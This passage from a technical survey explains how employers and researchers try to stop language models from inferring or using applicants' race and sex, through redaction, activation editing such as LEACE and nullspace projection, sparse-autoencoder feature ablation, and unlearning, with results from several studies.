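| Coarsen the value | "Bachelor's degree, economics" and "Atlanta area" | Detail is lost, and the coarse value may still be a clue |
| Issue a random record number | "Applicant 7F3K" instead of her name | Someone has to keep a separate table that links numbers to people |
| Rewrite the text | A cover letter in standard wording | The new text may change the facts or add clues |

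A redaction mark can itself be a clue. If software turns "women's chess club" into "[REDACTED] chess club", a reader can guess the missing word, because few men write "men's chess club". Cutting the phrase to "chess club" avoids this.

Coarsening an identifier weakens an inference but doesn't necessarily remove it. In the invented BISG example, an applicant's surname and a 70% Black ZIP code gave a 92% probability of being Black. If the employer replaces the ZIP code with a metropolitan area that is 35% Black, 50% white and 15% other, the probability falls to 71%. The surname alone gives 40%. The broader categories also need to be chosen carefully, because replacing "Spelman" with "historically black college" would hide the college but make the applicant's likely race more obvious.

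Record numbers should be random, not issued in order of arrival. A hash, or scrambled version, of the identity number is a poor substitute. The South African format allows fewer than a billion ordinary numbers, so anyone who knows the scrambling method can try them all and recover the original.

### Résumés with no names

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how much a résumé still reveals about ethnicity and sex once the name is removed. They collected 100 job ads in Singapore and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a résumé for each. They then made 40 more versions of each résumé, which differed only in an added short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The entries in each version suggested one of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one sex. For example, one Malay man speaks Malay, practices the martial art silat and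 helps manage crowds at a mosque, while one Chinese woman speaks Mandarin, plays netball and does yoga.

The researchers asked models to name each candidate's ethnicity and gender, and scored the answers with macro-F1. For each group, this measure combines precision (the share of people given that label who belong to the group) and recall (the share of the group's members who got the label):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

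Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a small group counts as much as a large one. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are Chinese and 10 are Malay, and a model labels everyone Chinese. Its accuracy is 90%, but its F1 is 0.95 for Chinese candidates and 0 for Malay ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

Macro-F1 ranged across models from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The test was easy because the researchers had deliberately chosen stereotypical markers, and the prompt's sample answer explained that rugby, Italian and Spanish suggest a Caucasian man. People could also read the markers, and 32 professionals in Singapore scored 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

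To find out which entries mattered, Tan and colleagues removed them one category at a time. These are the macro-F1 scores for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Categories left in the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |

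Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity, while activities, volunteering and hobbies revealed gender. A model that gave every candidate the same ethnicity would score 0.10, so without markers Gemini had almost no information about ethnicity.

When they tested models, the researchers always removed languages last, so no model had to judge ethnicity from the other entries alone. The tests therefore don't show that an employer could hide ethnicity by deleting the languages. Volunteering at a mosque or performing Bharatanatyam, a classical Indian dance, would surely still reveal something about it.

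### What happened to the hiring decisions

Eighteen models then acted as hiring managers. In one task, they compared each marked résumé with the version that lacked the extra section. The marked résumé won about 60% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The gap between the most and least successful of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. For jobs that neither sex dominates, the win rate was 64.8% for Chinese candidates, 60.8% for Caucasian, 59.3% for Malay and 58.0% for Indian.

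In the other task, the models scored every résumé separately from 1 to 100. The average group had a top-scoring version for only about 30% of jobs, whereas all 41 versions would have tied for the top score if the extra section made no difference. The best and worst groups differed by 6.3 points. Chinese men ranked highest on average in both tasks. Malay women ranked lowest on scores, and Indian candidates ranked lowest in the comparisons. Asking for a short explanation helped some models and hurt others.

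Some markers could matter for the job, as when a robotics club suggests technical skill. The researchers therefore ran a test with four models, varying only the languages. The Chinese version won most often with all four, although none of the ads asked for a language. The gap between the best and worst languages ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points. This test still doesn't isolate the effect of ethnicity, because about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese and an employer might value Mandarin without listing it.

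As in Karvonen and Marks's college test, hiding names did not remove the gaps. The size of these gaps in practice is uncertain, because real résumés are seldom so stereotypical. Since marked résumés usually beat unmarked ones, an employer who removes the section from some applications but misses it in others would disadvantage the applicants whose section was removed. It may be better to replace languages with a yes-or-no field for whether the applicant speaks those the job requires.

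### Clues spread through long texts

Longer documents are harder to clean because clues to the attribute are spread across many lines. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used Llama 3.3 70B to remove every message in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or background. The same model then guessed each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

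The weighted F1 scores, which count each group in proportion to its size, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always choosing the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When the model predicted a user's country or gender correctly, the first 5% of the user's history was usually enough.

By the published figures, the model identified gender correctly for about 76% of users, a modest improvement on the 66% it would get by always answering "male". It missed half of the women, often because it took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man. It also placed none of the 59 users over 45 in the right age bracket. Weighted F1 partly hides that failure, and macro-F1 for age would be 0.38.

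The result for country is weaker evidence about redaction. Zaman and Garimella used software that tags place names to audit what users disclosed, but not to decide which messages to remove, so messages that mention a city or a local bank may have stayed in. Many Brazilians also write in Portuguese, and deleting individual statements would not hide that.

### Rewriting the text

People have to notice a clue before they can delete it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) surveyed 240 Americans, showing each of them four short comments. From each comment, a language model could infer one of eight traits, such as location or occupation. Participants rated how likely it was that each trait could be inferred. They recognized the right trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% expected from random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation,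 at 21%.

The participants then learned which trait was at risk and tried to rewrite the comment to hide it. They succeeded in 28% of cases, and ChatGPT succeeded in 50% with a simple prompt. Among comments where Rescriber, a tool that detects personal information, found something to change, it succeeded in 24% when it inserted placeholders and 12% when it used more general words. For example, replacing "my wife" with "[NAME1]" hid that the writer was married, but replacing it with "a family member" did not.

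Rewording a comment without removing the clue was the most common strategy and the least effective. In a sample of 124 rewrites, it worked 37% of the time, compared with 63% for deletion and 67% for generalization. The researchers tried to pick equal numbers of successes and failures for this sample, so the percentages are useful for comparing strategies, but they overstate how often each one works.

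Some newer methods automate the search for clues. One model tries to infer the attribute, another rewrites the text to prevent the inference, and the process repeats. This can also remove useful content. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that the text can become useless when small models run the loop. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) points out that sending private text to a large commercial model itself compromises privacy. *GRASP* (2026) describes training one small local model to rewrite the text, attempt the inference and check that the meaning survives.

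A rewriting model can also add the attribute to a text that didn't contain it. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave language models 30 anonymous profiles of German job seekers and had them write a résumé for each under 40 names. The researchers then deleted the names and neutralized gendered job titles. A simple classifier that looked only at which words appeared could still tell male-named from female-named résumés 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% for Qwen3 8B.

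The profiles were identical, so the difference came entirely from the names. The strongest clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more for women. For these three models, the classifier could barely distinguish Turkish names from German ones (50% to 52% accuracy). An employer who uses a model to summarize or standardize applications should therefore remove the names first.

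### Adjusting a number instead of deleting it

Some revealing inputs are too useful to discard. Sharma gives the example of the length of a person's credit history, which helps predict repayment but also reveals age. A lender could cap it at a certain number of years. For features where no such simple fix is obvious, Sharma proposes an adjuster, a small model that shifts each person's value by an amount calculated from their other features:

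$$x_{\text{adj}} = x + g(o).$$

Here $x$ is the revealing feature, $o$ contains the person's other features and $g$ is the adjuster. Training looks for the $g$ that minimizes

$$D(x + g(o), Z) + \lambda\,\lVert g(o) \rVert,$$

where $D$ is the result of the proxy test described earlier, the highest share of group members $Z$ in any region of the feature. The second term penalizes large shifts, so a smaller $\lambda$ allows the adjuster to hide more. Training requires knowing who belongs to the group, but using the finished adjuster does not.

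Sharma removed an identifier from Californian census data used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. A low level of education had partly revealed that a person belonged to the group "some other race alone". Deleting education lowered the prediction's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The table compares the alternatives.

| Version of the education feature | Highest group share | AUC gained over deletion |
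|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| With strong random noise | 19.5% | −0.0003 |
| Adjusted by a neural network ($\lambda = 0.05$) | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Deleted | 11.4% | 0 |

The adjusted feature kept 77% of the original feature's benefit. Other settings of this adjuster that clearly reduced the group share kept 51% to 89%. Adding random noise hid less and removed the whole benefit. In simulations, every feature that had counted as a proxy passed the test after adjustment.

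Features that pass the test separately can still reveal the group when combined. Anyone who has the adjusted value, the other features and $g$ can recover the original value, since $x = x_{\text{adj}} - g(o)$. The lender's prediction model has the first two, and a flexible enough model could learn to approximate $g$. Adjustment therefore makes the inference harder but doesn't remove any information from the file as a whole.

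### When to stop deleting

After each deletion, the employer should measure again how well the attribute can be recovered from everything left. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) did this in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, using real applications to eight American IT firms. They matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar skills and experience, so that a classifier couldn't rely mainly on differences in occupation. They then removed clues in stages:

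| Removed so far | Classifier | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also words such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| The same items | Neural network | 0.82 |

Removing hobbies made almost no difference, unlike in the Singapore résumés, to which the researchers had added stereotypical hobbies. The choice of classifier matters, as the last row shows, because a neural network that took each word's context into account recovered much of the information about gender that the deletions seemed to have hidden. "Ballet" and "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, were among its strongest clues that an applicant was a woman.

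Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted up to 40,000 of the most revealing words, which lowered the gender classifier's AUC to 0.54. A separate model that predicted callbacks began to lose accuracy once that AUC fell below about 0.7. But they did not retrain the gender classifier after these later deletions. A new one could have learned from words that the old one did not rely on, so 0.54 may understate how much gender information remained.

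The employer should therefore train a new classifier on the redacted files each time, using the strongest one available, and test it on people whose files weren't used in training. It should also ask the language model that will make the decisions to name the attribute. The employer should check the most confident guesses separately, because average accuracy can be close to chance even when the attribute is still easy to infer for a few applicants.

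Deletion can stop when these tests do no better than chance, provided they are large enough to detect a meaningful difference. It should also stop when the next item to delete is something the employer needs in order to judge the applicant. If the attribute is still recoverable at that point, the remaining options are to change the model or not use it for the decision.

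## Suppressing the attribute in the activations

If redaction can't hide Imani Washington's race without also hiding her qualifications, the Atlanta employer could leave her file intact and edit the model's activations as it processes the file. Some edits are designed for concept erasure, meaning that no probe of a specified type can recover the attribute. Others are designed only to stop the attribute from changing decisions, and the best results in hiring come from an edit of this second kind.

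### Removing one direction after another

An obvious way to erase sex from activations is to train a probe for it and remove the direction that the probe uses. But a new probe, trained on what is left, often succeeds by using a different direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the two steps, a method they call iterative nullspace projection. For an attribute with two values, the probe in round $i$ has one list of weights, $w_i$. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so after $n$ rounds the activation $h$ has become

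$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h^\top w_i}{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}\, w_i.$$

The rounds stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the larger group.

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried this on word embeddings, fixed lists of numbers that each represent a single word. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%.

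Their other main test is closer to hiring. A classifier predicts each person's profession, from 28 options, using 393,423 biographies from the web. To measure bias, the researchers compared how often the classifier was right about the women and the men in each profession, then combined the gaps into one figure. On activations from BERT, an early language model, nullspace projection reduced the combined gap from 0.184 to 0.095, while profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

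Nullspace projection also did better than redaction. When earlier researchers deleted names and pronouns from the biographies, the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women was still 0.71. Nullspace projection lowered it to 0.425 on similar input without deleting any names or pronouns.

The BERT test took 300 rounds, and each round removes a dimension along with any other information that dimension carried. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' means, protected word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds did and disturbed the relationships among other words less.

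### Equal means and linear guardedness

A theorem in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why one direction can be enough. Activations linearly guard an attribute if no linear classifier can predict the attribute from them with a lower expected loss (the penalty for poor predictions) than a constant guess, which gives everyone the same probabilities. The definition covers every convex loss, including the one that probes usually minimize. The theorem states that activations linearly guard an attribute exactly when every group has the same mean activation.

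Half of the proof is short. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at the group's mean. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. So if all groups have the same mean, the classifier can't do better than giving everyone the score at that mean, which is a constant guess.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For two groups, its formula reduces to

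$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the group means, $\mu$ is the mean of all the activations, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much the numbers in the activations vary and how they vary together. The edit moves each activation along $\delta$. The fraction sets the distance, giving more weight to numbers that separate the groups reliably than to noisy ones. The edit moves each group's mean to $\mu$, so both groups end up with the same mean.

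On BERT activations from the biographies, LEACE reduced the gap between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Belrose and colleagues then retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the reduction even though the edit that equalized the means was still in place.

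### What linear guardedness leaves open

The gap could return because linear guardedness compares all women with all men, while the gap compares women and men in the same profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that the two comparisons can conflict. In an invented example, half of the people are nurses and half are engineers, and women make up 80% of the nurses and 20% of the engineers. After erasure, a linear score that helps to tell the professions apart has these averages:

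| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 1 | 4 |
| Engineers | −4 | −1 |
| Both professions | 0 | 0 |

Women and men have the same overall average, but within each profession the men score 3 points higher. Removing that gap while keeping the overall averages equal would make the score useless. Suppose all nurses averaged $a$ and all engineers averaged $c$, whatever their sex. Women's overall average would be $0.8a + 0.2c$ and men's would be $0.2a + 0.8c$. These are equal only if $a = c$, and then the score no longer distinguishes the professions.

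An employer filling one kind of job is in this position. If it fits an eraser on people from many professions, a linear probe might still predict sex among the credit analysts. He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalizes the means within each task category but leaves in place what the category itself reveals about the attribute. They tested it on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays. Ravfogel and colleagues took a similar precaution with the biographies by training each probe on people from one randomly chosen profession.

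Groups with equal means can still differ in other ways. Suppose that along some direction, every activation in one group is 0, while 90% of those in the other group are 1 and the rest are −9. Both means are 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way ends up with a constant guess, because its loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes about the −9s. But if the groups are the same size, a simple cutoff at 0.5 puts 95% of people in the right group. The later layers of a language model are not linear and could use such a difference too. The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser and holds approximately for new applicants.

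Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer so that later layers don't make the attribute linearly readable again. They fit the first layer's eraser, pass the edited activations to the second layer, fit the next eraser there, and so on. They tested this on parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. They doubt that any general method can defeat all nonlinear probes without destroying other information.

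Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to defeat them with a pair of neural networks. An encoder $e$ turns the activation $h$ into a new list of numbers, $z$. A decoder $d$ tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$ and the person's recorded attribute $c$. Training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h_i - d(e(h_i), c_i)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z, c),$$

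where HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence that equals zero only when $z$ and $c$ are independent. Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, $z$ has no need to contain it. If the decoder rebuilds $h$ perfectly and $z$ is fully independent of $c$, no probe of any kind can recover the attribute from $z$, and $z$ keeps everything else.

Training may not meet either condition in practice. The proof also assumes that the information worth keeping is unrelated to the attribute. This is false in hiring, where a degree from Spelman is both a qualification and a strong sign of race and sex. Simai and colleagues report that small departures from this assumption did little harm in a simulation. On the biographies, their method preserved more accuracy in predicting profession than the earlier methods they compared it with, for the same amount of leaked gender information.

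### Moving activations to a midpoint

Nullspace projection sets each activation's value along a direction to zero. Zero doesn't necessarily mean that race or sex is absent, because typical activations may lie far from it. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, propose affine concept editing, which moves the value to a chosen reference point instead. If $u$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $b$ is the target, then

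$$\tilde{h} = h - (h^\top u - b)\,u.$$

Suppose the mean activations for two racial groups have values of 3 and 1 along $u$. The engineer sets $b = 2$, halfway between them. An activation at 2.6 moves by −0.6 and one at 0.9 moves by +1.1, and both end up at 2. Setting the value to zero would move the first activation by −2.6, to a point below both groups' means that the rest of the model may rarely receive.

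Marshall and colleagues designed the method to control when a model refuses requests. Their reference point is the mean of one of the two groups. For race, that choice would give every applicant the value typical of, say, white applicants. Using the midpoint between the two group means avoids picking a group.

Karvonen and Marks used midpoints in the résumé study described earlier, where realistic details about the employer produced racial gaps of up to 12 percentage points. They learned the directions from short invented decision scenarios in which names signal race and sex. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group over every token and took the difference between the groups' averages. They divided each component of the difference by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. While the model read a real résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoints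 for race and sex at every layer and every token.

Dividing by the standard deviations helped preserve the abilities of the Gemma-3 models. But it tilts the direction away from the exact difference between the means, so the edited groups can still have slightly different means. The method therefore lacks even LEACE's guarantee against linear probes.

The edit worked well on decisions. In all four open models, it reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. This held for prompts with Meta's details and for a harder prompt that combined General Motors' details with an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In settings where a model had already shown little bias, the edit changed its average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

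Editing the activations along these directions, which were learned from names, also reduced the college gap described earlier. This points to the edit's main advantage over redaction, which requires an employer to find each revealing detail before deleting it. The edit can cover details that nobody listed, if the model represents them along the same direction.

To check for damage, the researchers gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In early trials, setting the directions to zero had also worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

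Karvonen and Marks wanted to neutralize the effect of race and sex on decisions, not erase either concept. They note that an edited model might still associate nurses with caregiving and so, perhaps, with women. Even if the edit leaves only a small gap in decisions, the model may still infer that Imani Washington is Black. The study covered only Black and white candidates, so an employer would need to find and test more directions for other groups.

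### A race subspace that depended on the prompt

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports less success carrying an edit from one prompt to another. The researchers gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B short invented profiles of university and job applicants whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. Instructions against discrimination did not help. One such instruction lowered Gemma's admission rate by 25 points and made its decisions more unequal.

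The researchers then looked for a subspace, a set of directions taken together, that represents race. They used distributed alignment search, which extends the patching described earlier from one direction to many. It copies the part of one applicant's activation that lies in the subspace into another applicant's activation. Training adjusts the subspace to make the model reach the decision it would have made if the second applicant had the first one's name. At the last token of the prompt, patching the best subspaces in Gemma produced that decision 85% of the time in admissions and 84% in hiring.

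To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across races. They measured inequality with a bias score, which is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions across the four races for each set of qualifications. It runs from 0 (all four races always get the same decision) to 50. The table shows Gemma's admission rates for the original prompt, which described applicants in sentences, and for a prompt that gave similar facts as a bulleted list. The subspace came from the original prompt in both cases.

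| Prompt | Edit | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | None | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% | 13.5 |
| Sentences | Averaged | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% | 5.8 |
| List | None | 42.0% | 37.3% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 9.5 |
| List | Averaged | 1.3% | 5.3% | 4.8% | 3.8% | 3.1 |

With the original prompt, the edit cut the bias score by more than half but overcorrected, turning a 12-point advantage for white applicants over Black applicants into a 5-point disadvantage. With the list, the bias score fell by two thirds, but only because Gemma rejected almost everyone. A model that rejects every applicant has a perfect bias score of 0, so auditors should report acceptance rates beside any measure of inequality.

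The admissions subspace also worked in hiring, where it reduced the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7 and raised acceptance by about 4 points. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the subspace reduced the score from 22.3 to 4.8. But averaging the whole layer reduced it to 5.1, so limiting the averaging to the subspace made little difference. The method did worse with Llama. It lowered bias by 32% in admissions, failed in hiring, and did not carry over usefully to any of the new settings.

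Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and took their directions from invented scenarios partly to test whether an edit could carry over to real résumés. Theirs did, but their study differs from Nguyen and Tan's in too many ways to show why. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and changed one direction per attribute at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan changed 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions at a single layer and token. That is a large edit, and removing 500 random dimensions made Gemma reject everyone in the original admissions test. Some of the failures may therefore come from the size of the edit rather than a change in how Gemma represents race. Whatever the cause, an employer that changes its prompt should repeat the swap audit, even if the edit stays the same.

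### Switching off features that drive stereotypes

A direction found by comparing two groups can mix race with class, age and anything else that differs between them. Sparse autoencoders offer a finer tool. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once:

$$h \approx Dz + b.$$

Each number in $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $D$ is that feature's direction. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They can switch the feature off by setting its number in $z$ to zero and rebuilding the activation.

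Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used this tool on Gemma-2 9B to see whether they could reduce stereotypes without stopping the model from recognizing race and sex. They gave the model names and asked which race or sex each suggests. They also asked it to assign a race or sex to professions, which has no right answer. They measured stereotyping by how far the answers for professions departed from an even split between groups.

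The two main methods for selecting features were attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's answer, and correlation, which finds features that tend to be active when a given group is present. The best results came from switching off the features that attribution found on the name tasks, up to 100 per layer. For race, stereotyping about professions fell by 34.2% and accuracy on names fell by 2.1%. For sex, stereotyping fell by 6.1% and accuracy on names rose by 0.8%.

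The edited model could still identify the race suggested by about 93% of the names. The edit weakened the model's link between race and professions, so it is suppression rather than removal of the inference. For many purposes an employer should want this, because a model that can't recognize names may also do worse at legitimate tasks, such as translation. But an audit that asks the model to name an applicant's race would give nearly the same result as before the edit, and the model could still use race in a task that the edit doesn't cover. The experiment tested word associations, so it doesn't show how much hiring decisions would change.

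Switching off features sometimes made stereotyping worse. When Shan and Mueller removed only the race features that both selection methods had found, stereotyping about race rose by more than 95% in some tests. The successful edit for race made answers more balanced for engineers and sheriffs but less balanced for janitors and carpenters. In a related task, where the model had to say how much education each profession requires, switching off the features chosen by attribution made its answers match US labor statistics 75.5% less closely, because it answered "Bachelor's" for far too many professions. Switching off the features chosen by correlation improved the match by about 31%. An edit that helps with one attribute can therefore be the wrong choice for another.

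In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) trained a probe to predict whether hospital patients were Black or white from the features that their discharge summaries activated in two Gemma-2 models. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. In both models, the most predictive feature was active on phrases such as "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

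When the researchers turned this feature up and asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent, the share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 points in the 9B model. Turning up a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the 2B model and raised it by 9 points in the 9B model. None of the models' explanations mentioned race.

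They next asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black. They compared the effect of switching the feature off with the effect of telling the models to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction | Feature off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
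| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching the feature off worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. The results were very different when the models judged real patients from notes on their hospital stay, or decided whether patients in written scenarios should get pain medication. Describing a patient as Black instead of white significantly shifted the models' answers in all five combinations of task and model that the researchers tested. They then switched off every feature they could link to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. This changed the models' overall leaning toward "yes" or "no" by less than 3%. It slightly reduced the racial difference in two of the five combinations and had no effect on it in the other three. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four combinations and overcorrected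 in the fifth.

The belligerence test made the feature look powerful because it turned the feature up. Like the steering experiments described earlier, this shows only what a feature can do to the output. In the realistic tasks, the race features contributed little to the answers to begin with. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be spread across many features in these tasks and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, removing the rest of the effect would require switching off features that diagnosis also depends on.

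## Training a model not to make the inference

Unlike an edit to the activations, further training changes a model's weights, so its effects last without any extra code. Developers who train a model in this way may have any of three aims:

1. The model won't state an applicant's race.
2. The applicant's race doesn't affect the model's decisions.
3. The model can't infer the applicant's race from the file.

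The Atlanta employer needs the second. The first isn't enough, because a model that won't name Imani Washington's race can still use it. The third may not be enough either, because a model could rate an applicant lower for her name without connecting the name to race, much as OLMo 2 responded to dialect without identifying users as Black.

### What training against prejudice leaves in place

Companies train chatbots to reject prejudiced statements, and most chatbots now pass tests that ask for their views directly. Bai, Wang and colleagues tested such models indirectly in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; a version appeared in *PNAS* in 2025). In their word association test, as *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes it, a model gets two names, such as John and Sara, and matches each with words from a list that includes "professional", "baby" and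 "kitchen". Most of the models that passed direct tests still produced sexist and racist pairings.

A model that pairs Sara with "kitchen" in a word-association test won't necessarily rate Sara's job application lower. Psychologists have long disagreed about what the human version of the test measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the view that it reflects regularities in a person's surroundings more than personal prejudice. For a language model, those regularities would be in the training text. Bai and colleagues present the pairings as possible signs of discrimination that other tests miss, so a swap audit is still needed to find out whether decisions change.

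Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that training can reduce bias in a model's answers to direct questions while increasing bias in its word associations. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which Meta had trained further to be helpful and safe. When they asked directly whether black goes with guilt, weapons or negative traits, the base model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the aligned model 8.1%. They also had the models match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". The base model matched "black" with the negative word 64.1% of the time and the aligned model 91.4%, where random matching would give about 50%.

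The researchers' explanation is that "black" and "white" can also mean colors. Activations from the smaller Llama 3 8B suggested that the aligned model treated the words as colors in the matching task, so its training against racism had no effect there. Fine-tuning this model to treat the words as races, using 431 examples, reduced biased matches from 97.3% to 42.4%. The explanation is less certain than the main result because the 8B model also gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct questions, so it didn't show the contrast between direct and indirect answers that the explanation is meant to account for.

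When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned 70B model gave the Black name the negative word only 38.5% of the time, a slight bias in the opposite direction. Names made race obvious enough for the training to work. The training might fail on subtler cues such as a ZIP code or a hobby, as it did on the word "black", but Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

Dialect is an earlier example of a cue that seems to escape this kind of training. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, argued that models can judge people by how they write while appearing unbiased when asked directly about race. In their 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues also found that dialect had effects, but these did not consistently disadvantage Black users. They tested the advice models give to users, so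 their audit does not replicate the 2024 study.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning methods start from a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose. To attack the inference from names, a developer might collect sentences such as "Nguyen is a Vietnamese surname". Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse by minimizing

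$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(x)\bigr],$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set and $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability the model gives to text $x$. The logarithm has no lower limit, so training can continue to push these probabilities down until the model can no longer write sensibly about anything.

The usual remedy is to add a retain set, which contains text the model should still handle well. The combined method, gradient difference, minimizes

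$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}.$$

The two terms on the right are the ordinary training loss on each set, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly training protects the retained text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler alternative to gradient ascent because its updates on a text weaken once that text has become much less probable than it was in the original model.

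Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations instead of the output. It trains the weights to minimize

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \sum_{\text{forget}} \lVert h - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_{\text{retain}} \lVert h - h_0 \rVert^2.$$

Here $h$ is the activation at a token, $h_0$ is the activation before unlearning, $u$ is a random direction and $c$ sets its length. The later layers would receive something close to noise on text about Vietnamese surnames, and nearly the same activations as before on other text.

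### Unlearning a stereotype

Developers can use these losses for the second aim by training the model to forget stereotypes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, apply NPO to stereotyped sentences and ordinary training to matching sentences that reverse the stereotype. They aim to make a neutral word equally probable whichever group the sentence mentions, without completely cutting the link between a group and particular words.

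They measured the result with StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped sentences and their opposites. Llama 3 8B originally preferred the stereotyped sentence 67.7% of the time, and unlearning lowered this to 51.7%. The model's score for choosing meaningful sentences over irrelevant ones fell by only 0.4 points. In a test on GPT-2 Large, that score was 35 points lower when they left out the retain loss.

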